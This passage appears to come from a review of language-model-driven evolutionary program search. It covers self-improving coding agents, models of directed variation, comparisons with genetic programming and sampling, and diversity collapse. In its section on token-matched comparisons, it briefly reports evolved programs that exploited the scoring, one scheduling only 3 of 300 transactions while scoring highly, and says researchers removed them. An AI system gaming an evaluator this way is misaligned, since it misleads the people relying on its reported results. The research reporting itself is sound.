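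| Benchmark | Language model | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

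On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold helped all three models. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no better than its predecessor. On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the first agent's score to 32.0%, slightly more than the evolutionary search had achieved. The evolved scaffold then added only about one percentage point. It may have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share.

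The evolved agents' gains also transferred between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a smaller gain over the initial agent's 20.0%.

The improvement in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent carried over to SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks. On the 207 tasks outside the set used for the search, the agent scored 40.1% with GPT-5 mini, compared with 34.8% for the first agent. With the stronger GPT-5, it scored 57.3% on all 300 tasks, slightly above the best officially checked result of 56.7%. The system with that result used a different language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, so the comparison does not show which scaffold was better.

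Agents could also change how they edit if they could retrain their own language models. Zhang and colleagues left this to future work because training a model takes so much computation. While the weights stay fixed, the same model writes the edits in every generation, so its tendencies may persist even if the scaffold changes a lot.

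## How much faster directed variation makes adaptation

Lo and Zhao's model gives the most precise prediction of how much directed variation should speed up adaptation. In their worked example, a population takes about 145 generations to adapt to a changed environment by selection alone, 22 with inherited learning, and about 6 when agents also search among variants of themselves. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and experiments that compare the methods directly usually find much smaller gains.

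### Growth regret

In Lo and Zhao's model, every individual in a lineage inherits the same probability f of choosing action a over action b. In each generation, the environment determines which action succeeds. Action a succeeds with probability p, and otherwise b does. Individuals that choose the successful action leave m offspring, and the rest leave none. Because all individuals face the same environment, a lineage that always chose a would die out the first time b succeeded. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p.

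Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses because its f differs from p:

growth regret = p log(p / f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

with natural logarithms, as in the rest of this section. The formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities (f and 1 − f) is from another (p and 1 − p). It is zero when the two sets match. It also gives the growth that a gambler's money loses when the gambler bets according to the wrong odds.

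If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, growth regret is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405, or 0.081. In a typical generation, such a lineage's growth factor is about 8% smaller than that of a lineage with f = 0.6. With f = 0.5, regret is 0.020. Halving the distance from the best behaviour cuts regret to about a quarter, because regret is roughly proportional to the square of that distance.

### Three rates of adaptation

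In the worked example, p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has f = 0.6 and belongs to the "adapted" lineage. The others form the maladapted lineage and have f = 0.4, which was best before the change. The population's regret depends only on its average f. Selection operates in all three versions of the model, and in two of them the maladapted lineage can also improve.

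| Mechanism | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Rate in the example | Generations to cut regret to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.162 | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 22 |
| Selection, inherited learning and search | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G_n(ρ) | 0.824 | 6.2 |

Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment, 0.081 in the example. Under selection alone, the ratio of adapted to maladapted individuals typically grows by a factor of e^Δ per generation, an increase of about 8.4% in the example. Once the adapted lineage is common, the distance between the average behaviour and the best one shrinks at rate Δ. Regret depends on the square of that distance, so it shrinks at rate 2Δ.

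With inherited learning, the maladapted lineage closes a fraction λ of its remaining distance in each generation and passes the result on. Lo and Zhao set λ to 0.1. After 22 generations, 0.9^22, or about a tenth, of the original distance remains, and regret has fallen to about a hundredth of its original value.

With search, the agent also generates n variants of itself before it learns. Each variant closes a random share of the remaining distance, between zero and ρ. An external evaluator picks the variant closest to the target, and learning continues from there. G_n(ρ) is the average of −log(1 − ρU), where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. With one variant and ρ = 0.5, G_1(0.5) is 0.307, so search adds 0.614 to the rate.

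Each additional variant helps less than the one before. Ten variants per generation reduce the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9. When ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of variants could close only half of the remaining distance per generation. When ρ is 1, G_n is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which has no upper limit but grows only about as fast as log n.

### The delay when the adapted lineage is rare

For most of the 145 generations, the adapted lineage is too rare to reduce regret much. To cut regret to 1%, adapted individuals must go from one in 10,000 to about nine in ten, which means their ratio to the others must grow about 90,000-fold. The ratio grows 8.4% per generation, so this takes about 140 generations. Lo and Zhao call the delay the "seed penalty". Each further tenfold reduction in the starting share adds about 28 generations, and a population that starts with no adapted individuals never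 adapts.

Inherited learning avoids this delay because the maladapted lineage can improve without being replaced. Its advantage therefore depends on how much of the population is adapted at the start. If half were already adapted, the same formulas would give about 40 generations for selection alone and about 20 with inherited learning, a twofold difference instead of a nearly sevenfold one. Luo, Miras and colleagues found a similar gain from inherited controllers in the robots they evolved.

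Lo and Zhao prove that inherited learning has a higher long-run rate than selection alone when λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 0.078 in the example. Search then raises the rate further. When λ is somewhat lower, learning can still reach a modest target sooner because it avoids the seed penalty.

Very slow learning can delay adaptation, however. With λ = 0.01, the population takes 223 generations, 78 more than without learning. As the maladapted lineage slowly improves, the adapted lineage loses the growth advantage that would have let it take over. The ratio of the adapted lineage to the maladapted one typically grows only about 60-fold before that advantage disappears. In terms of the Price equation, selection runs out of variance.

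### How much the assumptions matter

The "Darwinian" population in this model has no mutation, so it depends entirely on the few individuals that already behave perfectly. The difference between 145 and 6.2 generations therefore shows how much faster adaptation is with directed variation than with no new variation. In Avida, random mutation produced EQU in populations that started without it. Comparing directed variation with random mutation would require a mutation rate and a population size.

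The variants also always move towards the target. The main example has only one variant per generation, so the evaluator has nothing to choose between. The drop from 22 generations to 6.2 comes entirely from the assumption that this variant closes a quarter of the remaining distance on average. If only half the variants moved towards the target and the evaluator rejected the others, the population would need about 10 generations. If only one in ten did, it would need about 18, four fewer than with learning alone. Existing systems may be closer to this case. In the runs that Luo, Huang and colleagues recorded, a typical search improved on its best program only seven times in 100 generations.

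Counting generations doesn't show how their use of resources differs. Lo and Zhao partly address this by counting one unit for a generation of learning and an additional amount c for each variant. In the example, searching with one variant reduces the total as long as c is below about 2.9. When c is 0.05, the total is lowest with nine variants if ρ is 1, five if ρ is 0.5 and three if ρ is 0.2. On the hardest problems, where each variant can close very little of the distance, the total is lowest without any search.

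They do not estimate the compute that selection alone uses, where a generation may involve little more than copying. If a generation with learning used over 6.6 times as much compute as one without, selection alone would reach the 1% target with less compute, despite taking 145 generations. With search, the threshold is about 23 times. A language-model call can easily use thousands of times as much compute as copying a short program with a few errors, although testing the offspring may use more than either.

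The cost of model queries also limits how many programs a search can keep. *EvoSpeak* (2025), which presents a system that uses language models only before and after an evolutionary run, puts the usual population at around 20 programs when every generation needs model queries. The Avida populations in the EQU experiments had 3,600 programs. An agent that tests its variants in parallel can spend more on each generation without making it take longer.

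### Competition among helpful mutations

Lo and Zhao's model has no mutation rate or population size, but population genetics models include both. *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (Desai and Fisher, 2007) studies a population of N asexual individuals. In each generation, each individual has a helpful mutation with probability U, and each such mutation raises the growth rate by s. A directed operator that proposes more helpful changes would correspond to a higher U.

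When helpful mutations are rare, each one spreads through the population before the next takes hold. NU of them arise per generation, and a fraction of about s survive the early period in which bad luck can eliminate them. Each survivor then adds s to the population's growth rate, so the speed of adaptation is

speed = N × U × s²

In this case, ten times as many helpful mutations make adaptation ten times as fast. The formula holds as long as NU is much smaller than 1 / log(Ns).

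With more mutations, several improved lineages grow at the same time. They cannot combine their improvements, so when one takes over, the improvements found only in the others are lost. Nearly all helpful mutations arise in individuals whose descendants will die out anyway, and only those in the few fittest individuals matter in the long run. Desai and Fisher's approximation for this case is

speed ≈ s² × [2 log(Ns) − log(s/U)] / [log(s/U)]²

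As an illustration, take a population of ten million (N = 10^7) with s = 0.01, and raise U tenfold.

| Helpful mutations per individual (U) | log(Ns) | log(s/U) | Speed | Generations per mutation accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 11.51 | 9.21 | 1.6 × 10^−5 | 614 |
| 10^−5 | 11.51 | 6.91 | 3.4 × 10^−5 | 296 |

Ten times as many helpful mutations would only about double the speed of adaptation. The simpler formula would have overestimated the speeds before and after this increase by factors of about 60 and 300. In a population of 1,000 with the same values of s and U, adaptation would become almost ten times faster.

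If the size of improvements, s, doubles to 0.02 while U stays at 10^−6, the second formula gives a speed 3.6 times as high. In a large population, an operator that finds improvements twice as big can therefore speed up adaptation more than one that finds ten times as many.

These numbers do not apply directly to populations of software agents. Desai and Fisher assume that s is small, that the supply of equally helpful mutations does not run out, and that harmful mutations can be ignored. An evaluator that discards four fifths of the programs each generation selects far more strongly than a small s implies. Model-guided searches also tend to have few programs, so a smaller share of improvements may be lost to competition with other improvements.

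Language models may also avoid some of the waste by combining programs. Biologists have long argued that sex speeds up adaptation because it can bring helpful mutations from rival lineages together in one individual. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain several earlier programs, so the language model could similarly combine helpful changes from them in one new program.

### Repairing several bugs at once

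Lehman, Jain and colleagues made the clearest early comparison between the two kinds of mutation in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They put between one and five bugs in a short function that reports whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. Four of the bugs were misnamed variables, and the fifth made the function divide by three instead of two. A mutation operator succeeded if it repaired every bug in a single step.

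The random operator replaced individual elements of the program. This suited the task because each bug was one wrong element. Its success rate still fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts. The directed operator was a language model with 300 million parameters, small by today's standards, trained on changes programmers had made to code on GitHub. Its only instruction was "Fixed bugs." It could fix all five, and its success rate fell noticeably only with the fifth, which was a different kind of bug.

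The difference arises because a random operator makes each change independently. If it has a one in 20 chance of making each of five necessary changes, it makes all five together about once in 3.2 million attempts. A language model that corrects the first of four misnamed variables will probably correct the rest, because they are the same mistake repeated.

The test strongly favoured the language model, though. The bugs resembled mistakes that people make and fix, and the function contained a description of its purpose, which the random operator could not use. The test also involved no selection. An evaluator that rewarded each partial repair could have let random mutation fix the bugs one at a time, just as rewards for simpler operations made EQU possible in Avida. The experiment shows that directed variation can save many attempts when several changes are useful only together, but it does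 not measure how much faster a whole evolutionary run would be.

### Comparisons with genetic programming

*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) compared random variation over a whole run with a language model working alone. PushGP, a genetic programming system, evolved a population of 1,000 programs for up to 1,200 generations, using only examples of inputs and correct outputs. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote one program per attempt. Each method had 100 attempts at each of 25 programming tasks, with 200 examples per task.

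| Method | Information provided | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| PushGP | Examples | 17 |
| GPT-4o | Examples | 15 |
| GPT-4o | Description | 13 |
| GPT-4o | Examples and description | 18 |

Much of GPT-4o's advantage came from the task descriptions. On the Fuel Cost task, it succeeded in two of 100 attempts when it had only examples, and in all 100 when it also had a description. PushGP succeeded in 56. With both examples and descriptions, GPT-4o was significantly more reliable than PushGP on ten of the 12 tasks that both systems could solve.

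PushGP solved five tasks that no other method solved, although on four of them it succeeded in no more than a few of its 100 runs. Together, PushGP and GPT-4o solved 23 of the 25 tasks. The two methods therefore had partly different strengths, at least with a model of GPT-4o's generation.

The comparison does not show which method is more efficient. A full PushGP run can produce 1.2 million programs, whereas GPT-4o wrote one, but training GPT-4o required an enormous amount of computation. Hernandez and colleagues leave an equal-resource comparison to future work. GPT-4o also did not evolve anything here, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well it would work as a variation operator.

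The experiment with *EvoMO-SR* is a closer test because it replaced only the operator. Even alternating random changes with a language model's changes gave less accurate equations than using the language model alone. But the experiment did not match the compute used by the two operators.

### Comparisons with independent sampling at equal cost

A language model can also write many programs from scratch, without evolution. This independent sampling is a useful comparison because it uses the same model's knowledge but never builds on earlier results. If it does as well as evolution, the model's knowledge explains most of the success, and accumulated edits add little.

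*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) made this comparison on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models. The paper compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with independent sampling and "sequential" sampling. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, sees a random selection of those that ran, and writes another batch. Unlike ShinkaEvolve, this method does not favour programs with higher scores.

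Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so small differences mean little. Still, the results give no evidence that ShinkaEvolve adapts faster for the same money. ShinkaEvolve also took about ten hours per problem, while the simpler methods took one to three.

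How people set up a problem mattered more than which method they used. On one problem, where lower is better, all three methods improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. ShinkaEvolve also matched its best published result for packing circles in all three runs when the prompt included expert advice, but in only one of three without it. Some of the direction in directed variation therefore comes from the people who write the prompts.

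*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers measure the computation each search method uses. Studies usually give evolution and independent sampling the same number of proposals, but an evolutionary prompt contains the current program and some earlier ones, so each proposal uses more tokens. In 600 runs of three evolutionary systems with gpt-5-mini, proposals averaged between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and task. An independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. With equal numbers of proposals, evolution therefore got about six times as many tokens.

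The table gives evolution's best score divided by the best score from independent sampling, with the range across the three systems.

| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (placing points so that the smallest triangle is as large as possible) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Planning data transfers between data centres | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
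| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal tokens, evolution was ahead of independent sampling by at most 5% in 12 of 15 combinations of system and task. These figures exclude programs that exploited the scoring, which Oved and colleagues removed. One such program scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions and scored five times as high as independent sampling. Evolution's lead on that task almost vanished after the removal.

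The Heilbronn problem was the exception, where all three systems led by at least 23%. Oved and colleagues attribute this to a long series of possible improvements, each building on the last. Gideoni and colleagues' results on the same problem support that explanation. Independent sampling reached 0.0334, and both methods that built on earlier programs did better. ShinkaEvolve reached 0.0356, and sequential sampling, which ignored scores when choosing earlier programs, reached 0.0365.

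These ratios compare final scores, so they do not directly measure speed. The lower-scoring method may need much longer to reach a score 4% higher, or may never reach it. Evolution's scores were still rising when the comparison ended, while those from independent sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks, so a larger budget would probably favour evolution more.

The budget can change which evolutionary system looks best. In a companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), EvoX came last of three systems on the data-transfer task when each had one run, and first when each had 40. On the task of scheduling language-model requests, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX got its best results from four runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve got its best from 36 runs of 22 steps. A speed-up measured at one budget may therefore not hold at another.

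### Where directed edits lose

Whether a directed edit is worth the resources it uses depends on how often random changes would help. Suppose one directed proposal in ten is an improvement and, including testing, each uses 10,000 times as many resources as a random one. As long as improvements do not compete, random variation is more efficient if more than one random change in 100,000 helps by a similar amount. This favours random changes when programs are short, tests use few resources and single changes are often useful. In a related case, Pelleriti and colleagues found that a standard optimization method could do much of the work of tuning numerical settings without a language model.

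Directed edits are also at a disadvantage when a problem is very different from anything in the model's training data. Lehman and colleagues expected genetic programming to keep an advantage on such problems, because it can search any space of programs without having seen examples. The five tasks that only PushGP solved are consistent with this, although Hernandez and colleagues did not test whether unfamiliarity was the reason.

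A more capable model may not solve the problem, because Zhang and colleagues concluded from their 15 models that general capability and effectiveness as an operator are distinct skills.

Fast progress on one set of problems may also fail to carry over to others. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) says that FunSearch needs days of computing to design a rule for a given dataset. It also cites a large benchmark study in which many bin-packing rules evolved by language models worked well only on a narrow range of problems. If the items to be packed change, the search may have to start again and take just as much computing time.

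## Whether directed edits narrow diversity

Directed edits could reduce a population's diversity, which selection depends on, in three ways. The variation operator may keep producing the same forms. One lineage may take over through selection, and will do so sooner if directed edits give it a larger advantage. If many agents rely on the same language model, even populations that never exchange programs may end up alike.

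Each cause calls for its own test and remedy.

| Cause | How to detect it | What may counter it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator returns to the same forms | Count the distinct forms in a neutral run | Different prompts, filters for repeated proposals |
| One lineage takes over | Compare the number of surviving lineages with and without selection | Archives and islands that limit competition |
| Agents share a language model | Compare independent runs that use the same model with runs that use different ones | A mixture of models |

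The answer also depends on whether one compares the programs' text, structure or behavior. Programs may have different text but the same structure, and in Avida, programs that differed at every position could still behave identically.

### Mutation chains without selection

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed selection to study the mutation operator alone. They asked a language model to change a program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid change, whatever its effect, so each chain is a single lineage evolving neutrally.

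The programs steer an agent around a grid and are written in a small language with 17 basic elements, such as conditions, loops, sensors and moves. The researchers counted the distinct programs in each chain, and also the distinct structures, ignoring which action, direction or sensor a program used. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same structure as "if there is a hazard on the left, turn right, otherwise move forward".

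In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, produced 150 chains from 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. For comparison, Gurkan and his co-authors ran 150 chains with subtree mutation, a standard operator in genetic programming that replaces a randomly chosen part of a program with random code. The random chains visited about 270 programs and 143 structures each. The median language-model chain visited about 10 structures, and 87% of the chains visited fewer than 20. In those chains, over 93% of mutations returned to a structure that had already appeared.

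To check that this was not chance, they chose four of the instructions and ran each one 30 times from the same starting program.

| Instruction to the model | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
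| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

With the first instruction, the model explored about as widely as random mutation. In the main experiment, only 20 of the 150 chains reached 20 structures, and 15 of those chains came from five instructions that asked for creative, exploratory or structural changes. But the effect of wording was hard to predict. From the smallest starting program, an instruction to introduce "a change to the existing structure" led to 28 programs, while one that asked for "structural changes" led to 124.

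Some of the missing variety may come from the model following its instructions. A model asked for a small mutation can reasonably replace one action with another and leave the structure alone. But that does not explain why it kept returning to the same programs. In the repeated runs, chains with the "small mutation" instruction visited only 52 programs on average, although millions share the starting program's structure. Small random steps would have kept finding new ones.

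Many chains ended in short loops. In one typical run, the model tried a series of programs and then spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two of them. Other chains stayed near one program for dozens of steps, jumped to a quite different one and became stuck again.

Gurkan and colleagues also tested seven models or model versions with the same four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure. GPT-5 Mini, when set to reason through the problem before answering, produced up to 225 structures, well above the average for random mutation. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it. Models that explored widely with one instruction usually did so with the others, which suggests that how widely a model explores is a stable trait of that model. However, the researchers ran each combination of model and instruction only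 once.

The experiment used one small language, and models may vary their output more in widely used programming languages. It also examined only the programs' code, and programs with the same structure may have behaved differently. Subtree mutation can replace much of a program, while many of the instructions were for modest changes, so the two operators did not make changes of equal size. The language model received only the current program, whereas AlphaEvolve's prompts also include scores and several earlier programs, which could help a model get out of a loop.

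### Why repeated edits settle on the same forms

A model can produce this pattern without a strong preference. Suppose a program can have only two forms, A and B. In each generation, an edit turns A into B with probability 0.1 and B into A with probability 0.4. Nothing else affects the outcome, so the process is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

If a share x of the population has form A, the share with form A in the next generation is 0.9x + 0.4(1 − x). The share stays the same when x is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 80%. The distance from 80% halves each generation because 1 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.5.

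| Generation | Share of A if all start as A | Share of A if all start as B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | 85% | 60% |
| 3 | 82.5% | 70% |
| 4 | 81.25% | 75% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 77.5% |

After five generations, a lineage's starting form has little effect on its current form. Lineages keep changing, but each spends about 80% of its time as A. If edits turned A into B with probability 0.01 instead, the long-run share of A would be almost 98%.

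An operator that is as likely to change A into B as B into A would produce equal shares of the two. Avida's random replacement of instructions has this symmetry. In a long neutral run with only this kind of mutation, every program of a given length would therefore be equally likely, but some behaviours would be more likely than others.

This convergence has exceptions. If edits never change A or B, each lineage keeps its starting form. If they always change A into B and B into A, a lineage alternates forever, and its form in any generation depends on its starting form. The two-program loops that Gurkan and colleagues found come close to this second case.

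*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies a similar process in human language, which may help explain where the unequal probabilities come from. One person learns a language from examples and produces new examples, from which the next person learns. Each learner has a prior, which is the probability they give each possible language before seeing any examples. They update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, choose a language at random using the updated probabilities, and speak it to the next learner.

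Griffiths and Kalish proved that the languages in such a chain come to follow the learners' prior, whatever the first language was. The initial examples directly influence only the first few learners, while the prior influences every learner. Once each language's share matches its prior probability, learners who choose languages in proportion to their updated probabilities keep the shares the same.

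Suppose learners give language A a prior probability of 80% and language B 20%, and each learner hears one example from a teacher, which points to the wrong language 10% of the time. A learner whose teacher speaks A then chooses B with probability 0.09, and a learner whose teacher speaks B chooses A with probability 0.37. These probabilities are almost the same as in the two-form chain, and the long-run share of A is again 80%. With more examples, learners would copy their teachers more faithfully and the share would change more slowly, but it would still settle at 80%.

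If learners always choose the most probable language, the outcome depends on the prior and also on how much information passes between generations, and the chain may not reproduce the prior.

People converge in a similar way. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within one to four generations, the answers converged on a rising straight line, regardless of the starting relationship. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the same kind of chain to find out which answers a language model favours in advance.

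Program editing resembles iterated learning because each version passes through the same model. The theorem does not apply exactly, because the model's task is to change a program, not to infer and reproduce it. The wording of the instruction greatly affected the mutation chains, so any "prior" there depends on both the model and the prompt. The Markov argument is more general and applies to any operator that stays the same and has no memory of earlier generations. An agent that rewrites its own editing procedure changes the operator, so its lineage could move from one favoured form to another.

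### Selection and convergence in Core War

Selection can narrow a population even when the operator produces varied edits. In a population of 1,000, a single program that leaves 10% more copies than the others takes about 72 generations to make up half the population, if chance does not eliminate it early. A program that leaves twice as many copies takes only ten. Operators that produce larger improvements therefore leave rival lineages less time to improve.

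Selection can also make separate populations alike, as *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) found in the game Core War. Its programs, called warriors, share a circular memory that typically has 8,000 cells. A warrior can write anywhere in that memory, including over its opponents' code, and tries to make them crash while it keeps running. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for opponents before attacking.

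The system, also called Digital Red Queen, starts with one warrior and uses the language model GPT-4.1 mini to evolve a second warrior that can defeat it. In each later round, it evolves a new warrior to defeat all the previous winners together. The name comes from a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

Kumar and colleagues ran this process 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior. They described a warrior's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written warriors it had not faced during evolution. To compare code, they used an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts have similar lists.

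Over the rounds, warriors became better at defeating unfamiliar opponents, and the 96 runs became more alike in behaviour. The variance of the warriors' code across runs stayed about the same, however, so different programs were producing similar behaviour. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution in biology, where unrelated species evolve similar traits, such as eyes, through different genetic changes.

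The convergence was weak and appeared only as a statistical trend across many runs, not in every run. If the trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Behaviour also changed more slowly as each run went on, but this is partly expected, because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of the opposition.

Selection is the most likely cause of the convergence, since the runs became alike in what the evaluator tested but not in their code. It is less clear whether directed variation contributed. All 96 runs used the same language model, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment with random mutation, which might have converged on the same behaviour.

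The result does not necessarily conflict with the mutation chains, in which the code itself became repetitive. Kumar and colleagues compared separate runs that started from different programs, while Gurkan and colleagues looked for repetition within a chain. An embedding of a whole program might also miss shared structure. Digital Red Queen also preserves variety during each round, so its results do not show how varied the language model's programs would be otherwise.

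How far selection narrows behaviour depends on what the evaluator rewards. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. On average, an evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 27.9% of the human-written set, but together they could defeat or tie with 96.3%. These specialists behaved less alike than the generalists that evolved against a growing list of opponents.

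### Many agents with the same language model

Keeping populations apart does not make them different if they share an operator. In the two-form example, ten isolated populations would all approach 80% A. Independent runs of LLaMEA, another system that evolves programs with a language model, tended to arrive at structurally similar solutions, according to a study cited by Gurkan and colleagues.

Most of the direct evidence on shared models concerns ordinary text. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models' answers to 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages with people's answers. It measured similarity between embeddings, where 1 means two texts have the same embedding.

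| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Using two models instead of one closed just over half the gap in diversity between a single model and different people. Answers from different models were still more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, in which some of the smallest models produced incoherent text that made their answers look more varied. The human figures are less certain than the model figures because each prompt had only about three human answers, compared with 50 from each model.

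Such similarity scores are easy to overinterpret. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), an earlier study of the same question, found average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt share a topic and format, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas scored above the earlier study's main similarity threshold of 0.8. Answer pairs in general exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remained after this correction.

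Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the ideas directly. They asked 15 models from three companies for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. The rest used many rarer images, such as a pickpocket and a glacier. Changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety, as it did in the mutation chains. This suggests that a shared model may make one approach very common in a population of agents without eliminating the alternatives.

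Mixing different models may not preserve diversity when they receive only one another's output. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had groups of three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The models kept using new words, but what they said stayed close in meaning to the start of the conversation and varied less than Reddit users' discussions of the same topics. Neither combining different model families nor any other intervention tested reliably helped.

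Kong and colleagues raised the temperature of the model Phi-4, which controls how randomly it chooses words, from 0 to 2. Its vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but the measured diversity of meaning within a conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Change also slowed in a similar way when a single model read its own output, so conversation between models was not necessary. The models had no task and no outside feedback, which makes the experiment more like a neutral run than an evolutionary search. An evaluator that tests programs adds information that the models did not supply.

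### Archives, islands and novelty filters

Developers of program-evolution systems usually try to preserve diversity by limiting competition or rejecting repeated proposals. One widely used method, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type. The researcher chooses a few features, divides their possible values into a grid and keeps at most one program in each cell. Digital Red Queen uses two features, the number of processes that a warrior starts and the amount of memory that it reaches. The search then repeats four steps:

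1. It picks a program at random from the grid.
2. The language model writes a changed version.
3. The system tests the new program and finds the cell that matches its features.
4. The new program enters if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the program already there.

Suppose a warrior that starts many processes scores 90, and one that starts only a few scores 30. The second keeps its place until a warrior with similar features scores higher, and it is as likely as the first to become a parent. This preserves low-scoring warriors whose descendants may score higher.

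When Kumar and colleagues put all warriors in the same cell, so that only the best survived, scores fell, especially in later rounds. Diversity was therefore useful in Core War. But MAP-Elites protects variety only in the chosen features. A single lineage can spread across the grid, and a cell stays empty if the language model never proposes a program for it. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves programs for searching documents, uses code length and difference from other programs as its features. Programs that differ in these features may still use the same search method.

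Islands, which FunSearch also uses, slow the spread of a successful lineage. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the islands form a ring, and each periodically receives some of the best programs from its two neighbours. The agent working on an island decides whether to use the programs it receives. Each island also has its own MAP-Elites grid.

If every island uses the same model and prompt, the model's edits may still draw them all towards the same kinds of program. *Evolving Towards Better Codes* (2026), a search for error-correcting codes, counters this by giving each of its eight islands a different prompt. Some prompts describe a particular mathematical approach. One island builds codes from scratch and uses the current best only as a fallback, and another must invent methods without direct access to the standard tools. Programs still migrate between islands every six generations, so a good idea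 can spread.

Too much separation between islands can worsen results. In a test on one algorithm-design task, *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) varied the probability that the system would combine programs from different islands. Results improved as this probability rose from 0 to 0.5, the highest value tested. Results were clearly worse without a step that grouped each island's programs into clusters, even when the islands could mix.

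*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) filters proposed programs for novelty before evaluating them. It compares each new program's embedding with those of the other programs on its island. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system discards the program if not. This preserves variety and reduces the number of tests. ShinkaEvolve can also favour parents that have few offspring, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

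In packing circles into a square, filtering proposals gave much better results than accepting them all. Always editing the best program brought quick early gains but soon stopped helping, while results kept improving under the method that also favoured parents with few offspring. Using several language models was better than using one, particularly when the system learned which produced the largest improvements. These gains may have come from better proposals as well as more varied ones.

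A filter that removes repeated structures cannot make an operator more likely to propose new ones. A mutation chain that visits 20 distinct structures in 300 steps averages 15 proposals per structure, and most of the new structures appear early. With a filter, the system could skip testing the repeats, but it would still have to run the model queries that produced them.

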